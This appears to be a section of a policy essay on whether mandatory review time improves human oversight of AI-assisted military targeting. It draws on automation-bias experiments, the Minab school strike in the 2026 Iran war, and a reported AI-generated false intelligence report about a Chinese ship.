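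A minimum review time for each case caps the number of attacks only if the number of reviewers is also fixed. At ten minutes a name, one reviewer can approve at most 60 names in a ten-hour day. A rule could limit the number of reviewers or, more directly, the length of the target list. Armies would probably resist either limit far more than a delay, because it would restrict how much force they can use.

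### The objection from military tempo

Armed forces object that any delay gives a faster enemy the advantage. They often describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, so the side that finishes first can strike before the other is ready. Admiral Brad Cooper, quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said in March 2026 that AI can cut processes that took hours or days to seconds, while humans still make the final decisions. ARI concedes that even a five-second delay would be a disadvantage against Chinese or Russian systems that engage at machine speed. Requiring human approval is hardest to defend where the enemy jams communications, because a drone that has lost contact cannot receive that approval.

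The objection is much weaker for the targets that Lavender and the Gospel propose. Buildings don't move. A suspected militant may leave his house, so the last step before a strike can be urgent, but the question of whether he is a militant comes up earlier, when his name first appears on the list. Ten more minutes at that stage would rarely let him escape. Bo and Dorsey add that, according to critics, the loop was meant for settings such as air-to-air combat and is poorly suited to fighting in cities. They recommend "tactical patience", which means holding back to see more and develop more options.

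Checking the software's work also uses up some of the time it saves. A program may propose a name in seconds, but an analyst then has to find out who is carrying the phone and look for a second source. A fair comparison would measure how long analysts take to produce a verified target with and without the software. AI may well still be faster, because checking a lead is usually quicker than finding one. But if an army keeps all the time the software saved, it has probably skipped much of the checking.

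The right minimum deliberation time therefore depends on the target, and would range from none for an incoming rocket to the longest window for a man at home with his family. ARI allows for this, since commanders could require longer windows where many civilians are present or the type of target is ambiguous.

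## Would more time make the human check better?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the military experiment that comes closest to target approval. They asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to decide whether aircraft on a screen were friendly or hostile, based on the wing's taper, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. Each cadet did five untimed practice rounds, then ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden. In most of the timed rounds, the cadet gave an answer, saw advice attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

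The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, out of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, out of rounds with wrong advice only (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
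| Rejected correct AI advice, out of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows report the same kind of mistake as a share of different totals. The 3.9 percent rate is lower because its total of 516 rounds includes those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. The figures of 8.3 and 18.2 percent are a statistical model's estimates for only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They are the better guide to how often a person lets a wrong recommendation through.

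The 45 percent figure probably overstates how much people distrust machines. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in about 44 percent of rounds, which would give about 520 easy rounds with advice. That is almost exactly the number in the analysis, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

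Cadets switched almost twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to a label. Lavender had a similar label, the 90 percent figure from the army's sample check.

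The experiment did not isolate the effect of time, and no test round gave participants minutes to think. The participants were cadets who volunteered for a tiny course bonus and had nothing else at stake. They also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a name from Lavender sees the machine's answer first, which probably makes it harder to disagree.

### Experiments that change the time

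Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested time pressure on 28 pathology professionals. The participants looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what share of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later they did it again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both sessions they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers counted how often a participant's estimate moved from the right side to the wrong side of a 25 percent threshold that matters for DNA sequencing when the AI's estimate was wrong.

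This happened 19 times in 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 times in 280 without it, or about 7 percent either way. The countdown did increase people's average reliance on the AI, from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). In the cases where they ended up wrong, their average error grew from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points, but with only 19 cases in each group and widely varying errors, that difference could easily be due to chance.

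Relying on the AI was also reasonable, since under the countdown the participants' average error over all images was 15.3 points without the AI and 12.2 with it.

Removing the time limit did not stop experts from accepting bad advice. This is discouraging for the idea that time alone will fix the human check, but the study was small and tested a quick visual estimate. A pathologist learns little more by looking longer at the same image, while an intelligence officer could use ten minutes to open another file. The pathologists without a countdown could also answer at once, so the study did not test a minimum decision window, which would make people wait.

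Earlier findings are mixed, as Rosbach and colleagues explain in their review. Rice and colleagues (2008) found that people depended on automation more under time pressure, while Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that they depended on it less. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) had people predict students' performance with an AI's help and found that time limits made it harder for them to move away from an initial suggestion. The effect of time pressure may well depend on the task, so militaries would have to test it on targeting.

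Instructions can also change how carefully people check. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Those who had read a warning about possible system errors checked more intensively, and more checking was associated with better choices. Reminding people that they were responsible for the decision did not have this effect, although an earlier flight-simulator study found that responsibility for accuracy helped.

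A warning would hardly have been enough in Gaza, since B. already knew that about one name in ten was wrong. Letting people experience the system's failures in training might do more. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments in which people trained this way relied on the system less afterwards.

Their review also reports that crews in a flight simulator were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so a rule requiring a second approver may add less protection than it seems to. It also cites a study by Brauner and colleagues (2019) in which people who received wrong advice took longer to decide than people who received none, and were still less accurate. A log showing that an officer spent ten minutes on a file would therefore be weak evidence that the officer checked it well.

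### The war with Iran

The most recent field evidence comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

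American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) relays the Washington Post's claim that software made this pace possible by generating hundreds of strike coordinates that day. This evidence does not show that AI chose all the targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* gives the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. None of these figures shows how long anyone spent on a target.

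#### The school in Minab

On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Most of the dead were children, and other counts put the death toll at 175 or more.

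Much of the rest comes from anonymous officials, who told American reporters that investigators hold the United States responsible. By late September, the US government had not publicly accepted responsibility. Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published the inquiry on 23 October.

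The officials broadly agree about the bad data. Years earlier, the military had listed the site as a military facility. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed and recorded the change, but in a system with no link to the main intelligence database. These details appear in Ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting. CNN's sources added in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on some targets, including the school, was badly out of date (Libnanews (2026)).

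Reports conflict over the role of AI:

- In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
- In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators counted overreliance on AI among the causes, next to old imagery and staffing cuts (Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.
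- Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, the company behind Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. People failed to update a file, software passed the file on, and other people assumed that the software had checked it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but can amplify existing failures. The Pentagon can clearly make mistakes of this kind without Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and one on misidentified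 people in 2021, which killed ten civilians.

An extra hour spent reading the database entry would not have saved the school, because the entry's label was wrong. Ten minutes spent checking a recent satellite picture would have given the officer a good chance of seeing the football pitch. The 2019 note would have been harder to find, because the officer would have had to know about the other system. If commanders did bypass warnings, they already had a reason to stop, and a rule blocking any strike on an outdated entry until somebody had looked at the site again would have done more than a waiting period.

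The military also had plenty of time to check the building, which had stood there for years, because an attacker can check fixed targets before a war starts. It may have lacked the people to do it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career and that already in 2017 he could barely find people for it, though he saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence (The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*).

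#### The Chinese ship

The second case ended better. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that an intelligence report circulated in the US military in the spring. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials called off the operation.

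Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like ordinary, finished work.

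CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions, and Central Command had no immediate comment for AFP (The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026)). The episode therefore remains a detailed allegation. It also involved a general chatbot and a boarding, rather than a targeting program and an air strike.

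If the account is right, a longer look exposed the error, because officials went back to the underlying intelligence and found that it did not support the report. They had time to do this partly because intercepting a ship takes a while. Extra minutes with the polished report alone would probably not have helped, since its format hid the weakness. This is also a case in which somebody caught the error, and outsiders are less likely to hear about a false report that nobody questioned.

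### Options the reviewer never sees

In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports special operations forces, argues that a reviewer can fail even with enough time and no bias towards the machine. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software favours it. In the "triage trap", the software has already filtered out the other targets and the competing explanations, so the commander sees one candidate and can only approve or reject it.

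In one exercise he took part in, for example, an AI was watching a hotel's surveillance cameras for a man playing the other side. The man left through a side exit with his head down and a simple disguise, and the software ranked that camera's footage below stronger matches elsewhere. When another sensor suggested that he had gone, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised him by his uneven walk. The analyst needed time for this, but also a reason to look and access to the low-ranked footage.

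The West Point experiment had a small version of the same problem. In its harder rounds, one of the three features was hidden, so nobody could verify the answer by looking at the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues left those rounds out of their analysis of automation bias. More time would not have revealed the hidden feature. An officer who sees only a score and a phone number is in a similar position, because the screen doesn't show the explanation he needs to consider, for example that the phone has changed hands.

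Talbert overstates the novelty a little. Human staff have always filtered what reaches a commander, but a commander can ask an analyst what he threw out and why, while a targeting program may not have recorded this. A commander who sees only one target can still decline to strike it, but that is hard when aircraft are low on fuel and superiors want results. Talbert's main remedy therefore comes before the review, in military doctrine that would require these systems to show alternatives, competing hypotheses and their own uncertainty, even when this slows them down.

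### Approval as cover

Human approval may also lend legitimacy to a decision the person did not really make. Talbert describes someone who only confirms the software's output as "structurally present but functionally absent", and he calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. The public defence of the Iran campaign gives critics some reason to suspect this. Cooper stressed that humans approved the strikes, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human made the final call on Minab. Both may be right, but an approval means little unless we know what the person checked. Members of Congress more usefully asked whether a human had verified the accuracy of the target.

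A required review period could make the problem worse. After a wrongful strike, a military could cite the ten minutes on record as proof of care, and the officer would take the blame for an error that nobody could have found from the information on screen. But if the record showed that approving officers never opened an image of the site, investigators would have evidence against the military that the review was not a real check. Which happens depends largely on whether anyone outside the chain of command can read the record.

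### What the extra time is for

ARI is right that a real check needs time, although these objections show that time alone is not enough. Most of the remedies that critics prefer also take time. A reviewer who sees three competing explanations needs longer than one who sees a single name. Opening the original intercept, as somebody eventually did with the Chinese ship, takes minutes at least. Talbert himself wants selected steps to stay slow, and would have the decision-maker state in a sentence why the target meets the criteria now.

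Software could catch some errors without taking up human time, though. It could compare the date of a target's file with the date of the latest image and block any entry that is years old. The Central Command staff who expected Maven to do this were apparently mistaken about the product, but the expectation was reasonable. Such a check would take almost no time and might have stopped the Minab strike, provided that commanders could not bypass it. The officer could then spend the available minutes checking what the dates don't show, such as who is using a building now.
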